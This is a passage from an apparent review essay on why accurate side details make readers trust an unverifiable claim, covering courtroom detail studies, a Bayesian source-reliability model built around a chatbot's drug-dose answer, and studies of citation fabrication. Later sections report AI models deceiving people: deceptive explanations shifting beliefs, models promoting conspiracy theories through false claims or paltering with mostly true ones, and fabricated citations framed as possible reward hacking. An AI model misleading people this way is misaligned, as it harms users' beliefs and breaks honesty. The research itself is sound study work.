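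If the beldoprin answer called the tablets blue, a patient holding a white one might well trust the dose less. That would protect her from a wrong dose, but it would also make her doubt a correct one. Her doubt would be justified only if a model that gets the colour wrong is also more likely to get the dose wrong, which the courtroom studies can't establish.

### Studies that found little or nothing

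Other researchers have had mixed results with trivial details. Bell reports that in four separate studies, he and J. B. Jones (1994) found that minor details had no significant effect on how honest a speaker seemed. This may weaken the 1989 result less than it appears to, because a juror can decide that a witness who mentions Diet Pepsi has an excellent memory without thinking her any more honest.

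A master's thesis by Jones (1994), *The Influence of Perceived Memory and Perceived Confidence of Eyewitnesses*, is harder to reconcile with it. Jones found no effect of trivial detail on judgments of guilt, or on how accurate and competent the witness seemed. The thesis also varied whether the witness had a strong or a weak memory. Jurors who already knew that may not have needed to infer it from her details. That would explain the result, but the result could equally mean that the original effect is fragile.

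Heath, Grannemann and colleagues (1997) did find an effect in *Effects of Detail in Eyewitness Testimony on Decisions by Mock Jurors*. They had one group of students identify what people typically buy in a convenience store, then gave 283 other students a case about a robbery in such a store, with two conflicting witnesses. These mock jurors thought better of a witness who mentioned specific purchases, whether typical or unusual, when the opposing witness mentioned none.

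Iida and colleagues tested whether detail makes a witness more believable when there is already reason to doubt him. Japanese students read about a shop clerk who was only 50% sure when he picked the suspect from a line-up but 100% sure at the trial. Some versions gave no reason for the change. In others, the clerk said he had since remembered the robber stealing "some items", or "two Clorets and one Mintia" (brands of sweet). Students who read the detailed explanation rated the suspect's probability of guilt about 1.2 standard deviations higher than those who read no explanation. In a second experiment, the clerk instead remembered sweets that another customer had bought before the robbery, and the difference was still about 1.0 standard deviations.

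Most of that gain may come from having any explanation at all. The detailed version beat the vague one by only about 0.4 standard deviations in each experiment, which was not statistically significant with roughly thirty people per group. Jurors also had some confirmation of the clerk's new memory, because the defence lawyer in the script accepted that it fitted the indictment.

More detail can also make a statement less persuasive. *The impact of a statement* (Freedman, Adam and colleagues, 1996) reports three studies in which extra detail made a statement more persuasive as long as nobody questioned the speaker's honesty. When the speaker might have been lying, a moderate amount of detail was most persuasive. *Is truth stranger than fiction?* (Peace, Brower and Rocchio, 2015) also reports three studies, in which belief fell as the number of bizarre details rose.

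These results suggest that unverifiable detail can persuade, but not reliably. Two of the clearest effects appeared when one witness gave details that the other did not, which let jurors compare the two.

### The conjunction fallacy

Adding a detail to a story can't make the whole story more probable. The witness who says "he bought Milk Duds and a Diet Pepsi" can be wrong in every way that the witness who says "he bought a few things" can, and in some further ways. Suppose, with invented figures, that the boy bought something with probability 0.9. If he did, the chance that his shopping included Milk Duds is 0.8, and if it did, the chance that it also included a Diet Pepsi is 0.75. Then

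$$P(\text{whole story}) = 0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.75 = 0.54$$

Each multiplication by a number below 1 lowers the total.

People often judge a detailed statement to be more probable than a less detailed one that it implies, an error psychologists call the *conjunction fallacy*. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described a fictitious woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. When asked to rank several statements about her by probability, most people ranked "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" above "Linda is a bank teller". The first statement can't be more probable than the second, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

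Their explanation is that people judge how probable a description is by how well it fits. When a separate group ranked the statements by how closely Linda resembled the typical member of each category, 85% put the feminist bank teller above the bank teller. That ranking is sensible, because adding feminism makes the description fit her better, but it is a mistake to use the fit to answer a question about probability.

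Some readers may take "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is a bank teller and *not* a feminist, in which case their ranking needn't be a mistake. *Conjunction Fallacy* answers this objection with a forecasting experiment in which separate groups each saw only one of the two statements, so nobody could read the shorter one as excluding the extra detail. In a simpler case, Tversky and Kahneman asked separate groups how many seven-letter words of a given kind they would expect in four pages of a novel. The median guess was 13.4 for words ending in "ing" and 4.7 for words with "n" as the second-last letter. Every word ending in "ing" also has "n" as its second-last letter, but words ending in "ing" come to mind more easily.

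The jurors who trusted the detailed witness weren't necessarily committing this fallacy. The conjunction rule applies to two statements judged on the same evidence, whereas the jurors were comparing two witnesses. Suppose detailed witnesses identified the right person 80% of the time and vague ones 60% of the time. If the detailed witnesses who identified the right person also got the details right 90% of the time, their whole story would be true 72% of the time. A juror could then reasonably believe the longer story more than the shorter one. If Wells and Leippe are right, the jurors' mistake was to assume that detailed witnesses are better at identifying people.

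The beldoprin patient could make either error. She might think the whole answer is more likely to be true because its details fit together, or she might take the approval year as a sign that the chatbot is reliable about the drug and therefore right about the dose.

### A model's names, dates and figures

A chatbot has not witnessed anything, so readers can't take detail in its answer as a sign that it watched closely. They might instead assume that a chatbot that can give a drug's year of approval must have consulted a good source. None of the courtroom experiments tested this inference, and it could be wrong, because a model could have taken the year from a regulator's website and the dose from a mistaken forum post. Experiments on longer explanations written by models are closer to this situation, though a long explanation isn't necessarily specific.

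The courtroom evidence applies most directly when a reader compares two sources. Suppose the patient asks a pharmacist about beldoprin, and the pharmacist says she would have to look up when it was approved. Because the chatbot gave the year at once, the pharmacist may seem to know less about the drug, much as the prosecution's witness seemed to know less when she couldn't remember the Milk Duds. The patient might then trust the chatbot's 80 mg over the pharmacist's 40 mg. If the patient suspects that the chatbot's owner wants to sell more tablets, the results of Freedman and colleagues suggest that adding details would do less to persuade her.

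Bell and Loftus varied the detail *around* the identification, so they did not test whether a precise central claim, such as "80 mg in 24 hours", is more convincing than a vague one, such as "several tablets a day".

Detail could persuade readers without being a useful sign that a model's answer is accurate. Researchers can test whether it is a useful sign more easily with models than they could with witnesses, because they could ask a model thousands of questions with known answers and count the names, dates and figures around the right and wrong central claims. If wrong answers contained as many as right ones, an approval year given alongside a dose would be no reason to trust the dose more.

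## How trust passes from details a reader accepts to one the reader cannot check

If a source is right about several things, a reader has some reason to trust it about the next one. Szegőfi's team built a mathematical model of this inference, in which even a careful reader can end up fairly sure of a false claim. That confidence is justified only if a source that gets easy facts right is also likely to get hard ones right, but language models are often much better at easy facts than at hard ones.

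### A source that either knows or guesses

In the model, a speaker labels each claim true or false. A knowledgeable speaker always chooses the correct label, and an ignorant one chooses at random. The reader doesn't know which kind of speaker this is, so each statement can change what she believes about both the speaker and the claim.

Philosophers had already used models of this kind. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) describes one that Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann published in 2003, in which a reliable source is always right and an unreliable one answers at random. These models are *Bayesian*, which means they treat beliefs as probabilities and revise them with Bayes' rule.

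Szegőfi's team calculated how far belief in the target claim rises above its *prior*, the probability the reader gave it before anyone stated it. The *endorsement effect* is the rise when the speaker states only the target. The *total effect* is the rise when the speaker states the target and the accompanying claims. Subtracting one from the other leaves the part that the company adds:

dressing-up effect = total effect − endorsement effect.

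### The patient's calculation

Suppose the beldoprin patient thinks there is a 50% chance that the chatbot knows about the drug. She vaguely remembers a lower limit than 80 mg, so she gives that figure a prior of only 0.25. She is 95% sure of each detail that she can judge, such as the colour of the tablets. (These numbers are invented.)

First, the chatbot states only the dose. If the maximum really is 80 mg, a knowledgeable chatbot will certainly say so and an ignorant one will say so half the time, which gives a probability of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. If the maximum is something else, only an ignorant chatbot will say 80 mg, with a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. By Bayes' rule, her belief in the dose becomes

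$$\frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{0.25 \times 0.75 + 0.75 \times 0.25} = 0.50$$

The endorsement effect is therefore 0.25.

Now suppose the chatbot also says that the tablets are white. A knowledgeable chatbot would say this with probability 0.95, because that is how likely she thinks it is to be true, and an ignorant one with probability 0.5. The probability that the chatbot is knowledgeable rises to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.95}{0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.5} \approx 0.655$$

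With this higher figure, the probability that the chatbot would say 80 mg is 0.655 + 0.345 × 0.5 = 0.828 if the dose is right and 0.345 × 0.5 = 0.172 if it is wrong. Her belief in the dose becomes

$$\frac{0.25 \times 0.828}{0.25 \times 0.828 + 0.75 \times 0.172} \approx 0.62$$

The total effect is about 0.37, and the dressing-up effect is about 0.12.

Each further detail of this kind multiplies the odds that the chatbot is knowledgeable by 0.95/0.5, or 1.9. After five details the odds are $1.9^5$, or about 24.8 to 1, which is a probability of 0.961. The chatbot would then say 80 mg with probability 0.981 if the dose is right and 0.0194 if it is wrong, so

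$$\frac{0.25 \times 0.981}{0.25 \times 0.981 + 0.75 \times 0.0194} \approx 0.94$$

The patient first thought the dose was probably wrong. Five remarks unrelated to it then made her almost sure it was right, even though she made no error in the arithmetic.

In this model, a detail to which the reader assigns a prior of $p$ multiplies her odds that the source is knowledgeable by $2p$. If she has no opinion about whether the kidneys clear the drug, her prior is 0.5, so telling her that they do multiplies the odds by 1 and doesn't help to persuade her. But mock jurors trusted a witness more for mentioning Milk Duds. The model can't explain this because its speaker only labels claims as true or false, whereas the jurors were apparently impressed that the witness could supply such a detail at all.

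### Simulated readers

The readers in Szegőfi's simulations also differed in how firmly they held their beliefs. Two readers might both think a speaker is 80% likely to be knowledgeable, but a few statements would change that estimate much more if it were a first guess than if it were based on years of experience.

In the first simulation, readers updated their beliefs after the accompanying claim and again after the target claim. When they were confident that the speaker was knowledgeable, the speaker's endorsement accounted for most of the change in their belief in the target, and the accompanying claim added little. The accompanying claim had the most effect when readers were unsure about the speaker but certain that the claim was true. Both effects were weaker when readers firmly disbelieved the target. If this is right, accurate surrounding detail is more likely to sway a patient trying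 a chatbot for the first time than someone who has used it for years, although the experienced user may believe a false claim about a dose even without that detail.

The second simulation presented both claims at once, and the dressing-up effect still appeared. This matters because in the experiments it made no difference whether the target came before or after the other claims. If the dose comes first, a patient who revises her beliefs after each sentence and never goes back settles on 0.50, and the white tablets can then improve her opinion of the chatbot but not of the dose. Merdes and colleagues explain that this step-by-step updating causes order effects, while a reader who considers all the statements together reaches the same conclusion in any order. Szegőfi's participants, who saw each scenario twice, could easily consider the statements together.

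The third simulation used readers who took shortcuts. Some revised only their belief about the speaker or their belief about the claim, whichever they were less sure of. They could show a strong dressing-up effect, but only if they were less sure of the speaker than of the claims. Others made whichever revision changed their beliefs least. They showed a smaller effect because they drew conclusions about the speaker only from statements they already expected.

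### Whether people judge a source by its statements

In an earlier study, *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) asked participants what they thought of the speaker, which Szegőfi's team did not do. They had 131 people rate a source's reliability from 0 to 10 before and after reading a claim from that source. They described one source, Michael, to some participants as a clinical nurse specialist and to others as a drug addict. Michael recommended either plenty of fluids or valium for a severe cough. Expected claims raised the ratings of sources by about 0.45 points, and unexpected ones lowered them by about 1.12. When the team repeated the experiment with 79 other people, expected claims again raised the ratings, but the effect of unexpected claims was unclear.

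Another of their experiments, with 416 people, tested whether this trust carries over to a new claim. A speaker named Michael made an expected or an unexpected claim, then later said that a new medicine called Fluentem can prevent heart attacks and strokes. Participants found such follow-up claims about 0.64 points more convincing after an expected claim than after an unexpected one. Compared with no earlier claim, an expected claim made them only 0.09 points more convincing, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Most of the 0.64-point gap therefore came from distrust after an unexpected claim.

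Szegőfi found nearly the reverse. Believable accompanying claims raised belief in the target claim, and unbelievable ones had little effect. Differences in study design may explain part of the disagreement. Collins and colleagues told participants the source's occupation, and the model predicts that believable claims raise belief in the target less when readers already have an opinion of the source. They also used only one accompanying claim, which might be about coughs when the target was about heart attacks. Szegőfi's targets were already implausible, so their ratings had less room to fall.

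Even so, the model should have predicted some fall in belief. In the beldoprin example, adding a claim as doubtful as the dose, with a prior of 0.25, would halve the odds that the chatbot is knowledgeable and lower belief in the dose from 0.50 to 0.40. In Szegőfi's experiment, the data were about six times more likely if implausible claims had no effect than if they had one. However, the way the team selected its targets suggests that the rating for the target alone was a little too low, which could have hidden a real fall.

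Tests of the underlying theory have also had mixed results. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch found support for Bovens and Hartmann's account of how people revise their trust in sources. But *Source Reliability and the Conjunction Fallacy* (2011) found very little evidence that the same account explains judgments in problems like the one about Linda the bank teller. The theory may describe how people respond to a speaker but not how they judge probabilities in general.

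### Rival explanations

Other explanations fit some of the dressing-up results, and most don't require the reader to think about the source. Message length is the easiest to dismiss, because implausible claims of the same length did not make the target claim more believable.

Ease of reading is a more plausible explanation. McLennan (2023), in *How do people assess the truth of partially-familiar claims*, a master's thesis in psychology, reviews evidence that people mistake ease of processing for truth. They rate statements as truer when the colours make them easier to read, and they find the rhyming "woes unite foes" truer than "woes unite enemies". Believable sentences might likewise make the next sentence easier to take in, which would explain why the same believable statements made both the target and its opposite more believable. But this effect disappeared when a different speaker made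 the believable statements, and changing the speaker should not have made the target much harder to read.

A false claim may also seem more believable because a true claim has made its subject familiar. McLennan tested this in three experiments with trivia. For example, someone might read that the Nile flows northwards and later judge the false claim that it is the longest river in Asia. Participants accepted repeated claims more often than new ones, but they accepted partly familiar claims about as often as new ones. The claims were separate pieces of trivia rather than parts of one speaker's message, so the experiments don't directly test how accurate details affect belief in a false claim that accompanies them. But they suggest that a familiar subject is not enough to make a claim more believable. Familiarity also doesn't explain why implausible claims on the same topic failed to make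 Szegőfi's target claims more believable.

Communication researcher Timothy Levine's truth-default theory holds that people believe what they are told until something makes them suspicious. Szegőfi's participants rated the targets below the midpoint even when they saw nothing else, so they were evidently not accepting everything. The lack of an order effect also counts against the theory. Szegőfi further argues that people can only become suspicious of a statement if they are already checking it in some way. A defender could reply that a quick, effortless check runs all the time and occasionally sets off a slower one, but that version would be much harder to distinguish from Szegőfi's own view.

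A last possibility is that readers form a habit of agreeing, so after accepting several statements they accept the next. Participants rated only the target in each scenario, so they had not already rated the other claims favourably, though they may have agreed with them silently. This habit could explain why the opposite of the target also became more believable and why implausible claims did not help, but not why agreement with one speaker didn't carry over to another.

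The experiment with two speakers therefore provides most of the evidence for ruling out both ease of reading and a habit of agreeing. Trust in the source is still the best available explanation, but the case for it depends heavily on that one small experiment.

### One reliability for every claim

The calculation that gave 0.94 assumed that the chatbot either knows everything about beldoprin or guesses about everything, so a chatbot that knows the colour of the tablets must also know the dose. This simplification makes the details very persuasive. In an extended version of Szegőfi's model, which also allows for dishonest speakers, a speaker can know about one claim and not another. The claims are linked only by the speaker's overall rate of knowledge, which the reader has to estimate.

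The following table shows how much the connection between the claims matters by changing only that connection and keeping the same starting figures. In the middle column, the patient begins by treating every rate of knowledge from 0 to 100% as equally likely.

| Details the patient accepts | Chatbot knows everything or nothing | Chatbot knows some share of the claims | Details tell her nothing about the dose |
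|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Five | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Nineteen | above 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.50 |

In the last column, being right about the details has no bearing on whether the chatbot knows the dose. Its statement should still raise the patient's belief from 0.25 to 0.50, because she thought from the start that it had an even chance of knowing. But the details should not raise her belief further, however many there are. The same is true if she is already certain that the chatbot knows exactly half of all claims, because correct answers can't change that estimate.

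So two patients could read the same answer and both reason correctly, yet one could end up nearly certain of the dose while the other remained undecided. They would differ only in how likely they assumed a source that knows one fact is to know another. Researchers can measure that likelihood for a language model.

### A model's accuracy on common and rare facts

Language models can be far more accurate about some kinds of fact than about others that look just as precise. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) asked models including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash for closing values of the S&P 500 share index, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. Both model families were right about the index more than 90% of the time. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score about half the time. No model was reliable on lottery numbers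 for any year. Giving the models more time to reason did not meaningfully improve their recall.

Davidson and colleagues attribute the differences to how much text exists about each subject. Someone who tested GPT 5.4 on twenty share-index values could be very impressed and then trust it on a lottery draw, where its record is poor. Davidson and colleagues tested what the models had memorised, so a chatbot that searches the web could do much better.

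Obscure subjects don't always cause such a large drop in accuracy. *CommonWhy* (2026) tested commonsense reasoning about the causes of facts about well-known and little-known people, places and things. OpenAI's o3, an older model, was right 68.5% of the time on well-known subjects and 67.9% on little-known ones. All the models did somewhat worse on little-known subjects, though, and even logically correct answers often contained invented facts, especially when the subject was obscure. *Beyond Questions* (2026) sorted 600 subjects by popularity and found that the effect of popularity on accuracy depended on the model. A patient therefore can't assume that rare facts reduce every chatbot's accuracy by the same amount.

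Citations are a harder test, because a model must get the authors, title, journal and year all right. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) compared questions whose sources were well known, obscure or non-existent. With one type of prompt, models fabricated 16% of citations for the well-known sources, 29% for the obscure ones and 55% when no correct citation was available. With another, all three rates were below 14%, and the rate for obscure sources was the lowest. So a request's wording can matter as much as the fact's rarity.

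The genuine citations also tend to be the ones a reader would recognise. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes an analysis of 274,000 references that GPT-4o generated. Between 40% and 50% existed, and about 90% of those were among the most-cited tenth of papers in their field. A researcher who recognises three famous papers in a list might conclude that the model knows the literature and accept a fourth, obscure one. But famous papers are the easiest for a model to get right, so their presence is weak evidence that the fourth exists.

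A complete citation can still be fabricated. The same review reports that in a 2023 study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 18% of fabricated citations included a hyperlink, compared with 5% of real ones. The fabricated citations also named real journals, which gave readers a familiar detail to accept.

A citation's date and whether it reappears in a second answer are more useful signs of whether it is real. *GhostCite* (2026) found that the share of citations that were fabricated rose from 28% for those dated 2000 to 99% for those dated 2025. Real citations were also more likely than fabricated ones to reappear when the researchers repeated the request. A reader could therefore ask the question twice, although a model that has memorised a wrong figure will repeat that too.

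The rate at which models fabricate medical references also varies widely, from 10% for the best model to 98% for the worst in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026). A patient who has learned to trust one chatbot's references therefore has little reason to extend that trust to another's.

These studies mostly compare average accuracy on different kinds of fact, and a gap between averages doesn't prove that accuracy on easy facts is unrelated to accuracy on hard ones. A model that describes a drug's colour, uses and side effects correctly may well have been trained on more text about that drug, which would make it more likely to get the dose right. A researcher could measure how much more likely by collecting answers about many little-known drugs and comparing how often the dose is right when the easy details are right and when they are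 wrong.

### When the inference is sound

Correct details are good evidence about the dose only if a model that didn't know the dose would probably have got them wrong. Suppose that models that know a drug's maximum dose get each easy detail right 99% of the time, and models that don't know it still get each one right 97% of the time. Even if the patient confirmed all nineteen details, and each was an independent test, the odds that the chatbot knows the dose would rise by a factor of only

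$$\left(\frac{0.99}{0.97}\right)^{19} \approx 1.5$$

Her confidence in the 80 mg figure should then rise from 0.50 to about 0.57. If she assumed the chatbot was either always right or no better than chance, she would be almost certain of the figure.

She would learn more by checking harder details. Suppose she checked five facts, each of which a model would always get right if it knew the dose, but only half the time if it didn't. If all five were correct, the odds would rise by a factor of $2^5$, or 32, and she could reasonably give the dose a probability of about 0.96, though it could still be wrong. She could check other doses, such as the reduced one for people with kidney disease, because a model that knows those has probably learned from a source that also gives the maximum.

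Accurate details are even weaker evidence of reliability when the source chose them to win trust. A propagandist picks statements that the audience will accept, so their accuracy shows only that the propagandist knows the audience. A chatbot can unintentionally combine familiar facts with an error the reader cannot check, because the facts it is most likely to have learned are the widely known ones that readers are also most likely to recognise.

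It also matters whether the patient has checked the details or merely finds them believable. Merdes and colleagues simulated readers who received ten reports from one source and judged its reliability by how well the reports matched what they already believed. These readers were hardly more accurate in the end than readers who never changed their level of trust. When the source was consistently wrong, readers who began by trusting it mildly did not find out, because its reports agreed with one another and gradually changed the beliefs they used to judge it. Readers could learn the source's real reliability only in some of the cases where the simulation gave them good information in advance about how often the claim was true, and even then their beliefs about the claim itself improved little.

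*Dressing-up disinformation* recommends giving people more independent information about how trustworthy a source is. For the beldoprin patient, the most useful information would be the chatbot's record on drug doses, because its overall accuracy also reflects many easier facts. Asking another chatbot would help less than she might expect. Davidson and colleagues found that even on share-index values, where both families of models did well, the two families' errors coincided more than twice as often as chance would predict.

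## What readers of model-written answers believe

Researchers have also tested what people believe after reading a language model's answers or talking with the model. In some studies, participants rated a finished answer that contained a deliberate error. Other studies had a model argue for a false claim and measured how much it changed participants' minds. Participants often believed the falsehoods, but the study designs make it hard to tell how much the true statements nearby contributed.

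### Subtle and blatant errors

In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, answer 54 general-knowledge questions. They checked that the answers were correct, then had the model write two false versions of each, one with subtle fabrications and one with blatant ones. In one case, the subtle version changed a colour from white to a "pale violet hue", while the blatant version changed it to neon green and added that space agencies had closely guarded this secret.

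The team analysed ratings from 419 people in the United States. Each person read six true answers, six subtly wrong ones and six blatantly wrong ones, and rated their accuracy from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). About half the participants saw, with every answer, a warning that it might contain inaccurate information. The team counted an error as detected if the reader gave the answer a 1 or a 2.

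| Answer | Rating, no warning | Rating, warning | Errors detected, no warning | Errors detected, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 3.98 | 4.00 | – | – |
| Subtly wrong | 3.29 | 3.13 | 25% | 32% |
| Blatantly wrong | 2.56 | 2.30 | 48% | 57% |

Without a warning, readers rated the subtly wrong answers about 0.7 points higher than the blatantly wrong ones. This may be because the subtle versions kept more of the true answer, or because their false claims were closer to the truth. The blatant claim about a secret neon green, for example, would sound absurd whatever detail surrounded it. The experiment can't separate these explanations, so it doesn't measure belief uplift.

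The detection rates for subtle errors are probably too low. On this scale, a 4 meant "somewhat accurate", which fairly describes an answer with one small mistake. If the beldoprin patient learned that one of the twenty statements was wrong, she could reasonably give the answer a 4, and the team would count that as a failure to detect the error. The half-truth experiments had a similar problem, because their participants also rated whole messages. To find out whether readers believe a false claim, researchers have to ask about that claim directly.

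The warning lowered ratings of subtly wrong answers by 0.16 points and of blatantly wrong ones by 0.26, and left ratings of true answers almost unchanged. It therefore made readers slightly better at telling false answers from true ones, but it did not make them less likely to like or share a false answer.

### Checking an answer with a search

*Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with 560 people, tested whether web searches help readers find such errors. The answers came from GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1. One group saw only the answers, a second also saw three Google results for each question, and a third ran the searches themselves.

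| Answer | No search results | Results supplied | Own search |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 3.98 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
| Subtly wrong | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
| Blatantly wrong | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.63 |

Search results helped people tell subtly wrong answers from true ones. The gap in ratings between the two was 0.32 points without search results, 0.62 when the researchers supplied them and 0.74 when people searched for themselves. Subtly wrong answers still scored above the midpoint of 3, although about nine in ten search results contained a correct answer. Some of those answers may have been partly true and deserved their ratings.

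Participants who had search results also rated the model lower overall, at about 3.3 out of 5 compared with 3.55 in the group without them. Nahar and colleagues point out the dilemma for developers: making errors easier to catch may make their product less popular.

Unlike surrounding detail, a search gives the reader evidence about the claim itself. In this experiment, the search box already contained a query about the question, so people did not have to decide what to look up. The beldoprin patient would have to choose the dose from twenty statements to check. If she looked up the colour of the tablets instead, the search would confirm a true statement and might leave her more confident in the false dose.

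### Reasons for a wrong verdict

Research led by the cognitive scientist Mark Steyvers found that longer explanations from a model made people more confident in its answers, even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. In the dressing-up experiments, however, a longer message did not make a doubtful claim more believable if the extra statements were implausible. These findings are compatible because a model's longer explanations usually consist of plausible statements.

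Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, compared wrong verdicts with and without reasons. They had 589 people rate 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, participants saw a model's verdict on the headline and could revise their answer. Some participants saw only "This is true" or "This is false", while others also saw an explanation that GPT-3 had written. The verdict was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. The team's regression implies these average ratings:

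| Headline | Right verdict alone | Right verdict, explained | Wrong verdict alone | Wrong verdict, explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | 1.68 | 1.61 | 2.39 | 2.64 |
| True | 3.62 | 3.77 | 2.61 | 2.36 |

Adding an explanation to a wrong verdict raised belief in false headlines by 0.25 points. The wrong verdict alone had a larger effect. People who saw it without an explanation rated false headlines 0.71 points higher than people who saw the right verdict.

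Explanations made no such difference when another 610 people judged trivia statements. Those who saw a wrong verdict on a false statement rated it about 3.5 with or without an explanation. The estimate is imprecise, so the effect could still be nearly as large as the one for headlines. A wrong verdict alone also left people believing false trivia much more than false headlines. People may know so little about trivia that they accept the verdict, in which case an explanation would add little.

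Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed beliefs more than honest ones, by about 0.3 points for headlines and 0.4 for trivia. The deceptive explanations weren't necessarily better arguments, because someone who already doubts a false headline can become only slightly more doubtful when the model agrees, but much less doubtful when it disagrees.

For false headlines, the effect of a deceptive explanation was about 0.35 points weaker when its reasoning did not support the verdict. This fits van Moort and Rapp's finding that false statements misled readers only when the context supported them. However, people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline's topic were more likely to believe it after a deceptive explanation.

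To illustrate the danger, the team imagines a chatbot that blames the climate crisis on vaccine production. The chatbot surrounds this false claim with accurate details, mentioning lyophilisation (freeze-drying) and chromatography, which manufacturers do use to make vaccines. There is no evidence that either process releases significant greenhouse gases. But the experiment compared explanations with no explanations, so it can't show whether accurate details persuade people more than inaccurate ones.

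### Misleading people with mostly true statements

Models can also argue for a falsehood over several turns of conversation. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested this in four studies with 3,996 Americans, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026). Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. They then chatted with a model that argued either for or against the theory, and rated their confidence again. An automated fact-check classed about nine in ten of the theories as false.

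The first two studies used versions of GPT-4o that were free to make false claims. In the third, researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The table covers the participants whose model was told to argue for the theory.

| Study | Share of the model's supporting claims that were false | Average change in belief |
|---|---|---|
| First, no restriction | 26.5% | +13.6 points |
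| Second, no restriction | 22.8% | +11.9 points |
| Third, true statements only | 5.9% | +4.6 points |

Most of the model's claims were accurate even without the restriction. With it, belief still rose, but by over 60% less than in the second study. The model remained almost as good at arguing people out of a conspiracy theory, lowering belief by 11.0 points in the third study, compared with 12.9 in the second.

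Part of the reduction came from conversations in which the model did not do as it was told. In about 15% of them it made no attempt to promote the theory, often because the accurate facts it presented led it to argue the other way. Belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations. If $x$ is the average change in the rest, then

$$0.852x + 0.148 \times (-14.4) \approx 4.6$$

which makes $x$ about 8 points. A model that did argue for the theory, with mostly true statements, therefore kept roughly two thirds of the effect it had without the restriction. The team's own estimate is 64%.

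Costello and colleagues call this paltering. A model can emphasise suggestive facts, leave out context, or place true statements side by side so that they seem to imply something false. The third study isn't a pure example of paltering, because some of the model's claims were false. The team also treats the study as exploratory and recruited its participants separately, so other differences between the samples could have affected the comparison. But about 94% of the supporting claims were not rated false, and participants still believed the theory more afterwards.

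In this kind of paltering, the true statements serve as evidence for the false conclusion, so the study resembles van Moort and Rapp's supportive contexts more than the dressing-up experiments. Telling the model to be truthful also affected which arguments it could make and whether it argued for the theory at all, as well as how accurate its claims were.

In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief rose by 10.7 points in the first study, 11.5 in the second and 5.1 in the third, close to each study's average. Larger increases might be expected if accurate statements make a false conclusion more convincing, but these comparisons are weak evidence because some conspiracy theories have more true facts to draw on than others and may also be easier to believe.

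The fourth study used newer models and again allowed them to make false claims. Grok 4 raised belief in the theories by 20.9 points although 82% of its supporting claims were false, and Gemini 3 Pro raised it by 16.1 points with 89% false. Claude Opus 4.6 had the largest effect, 23.2 points, with 41% false. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories or refused to promote them, and belief fell by 14.0 points. Three models are too few to show how accuracy affects persuasion, but these results show that a model can mislead people even when most of the detail supporting a false claim is also false.

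This is consistent with the dressing-up effect, which depends on whether readers believe the other statements are accurate. Conversations typically lasted between five and ten minutes, so participants had little chance to check the claims, and false ones may have seemed as accurate as true ones. In the first study, people who talked with a model promoting a conspiracy theory even trusted AI more afterwards, by about half a point on a seven-point scale.

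To correct these beliefs, the researchers used a second conversation to rebut the model's false claims. In the first two studies, belief ended up lower than it had been at the start. This kind of correction would be harder if a model had misled someone using only true statements, because there would be no false claims to rebut.

### How many claims a model makes

The number of claims may matter more than their accuracy. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss politics with models trying to change their minds. The experiments covered 707 political issues and 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a position on a 100-point scale, and the team compared their ratings with those of people who had not had a persuasive conversation.

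Models persuaded people most when told to provide facts and evidence, shifting opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Across eight strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points. This is a correlation, and the strategies also differed in other ways, such as whether the model told stories or made moral appeals.

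An automated check, which the team validated against professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of the claims as accurate. But the most persuasive combinations were often less accurate. When instructed to use facts and evidence, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate.

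This could mean that false claims are especially persuasive, or that models make more mistakes when they produce more claims. Hackenburg and colleagues found some evidence for the second explanation. Once they accounted for the total number of claims, they found no evidence that a larger number of false claims made a model more persuasive. In one experiment, they told a model to use fabricated information, and it did not become significantly more persuasive. But this was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

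If false claims persuaded readers exactly as well as true ones, the total number of claims would predict persuasion and the number of false ones would add nothing to the prediction. The team found this pattern, so the results don't show that readers ignored the false claims. The same pattern could arise if many facts and figures simply made the model seem well informed, much as details like Milk Duds and a Diet Pepsi made a witness seem observant.

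The study measured agreement with political positions, which usually aren't matters of fact, so it doesn't show how many people believed any particular false claim. Its results may also overstate the effect of a single written answer, because conversations were 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from GPT-4o and 52% more persuasive than one from GPT-4.5.

### Assistants with good and bad records

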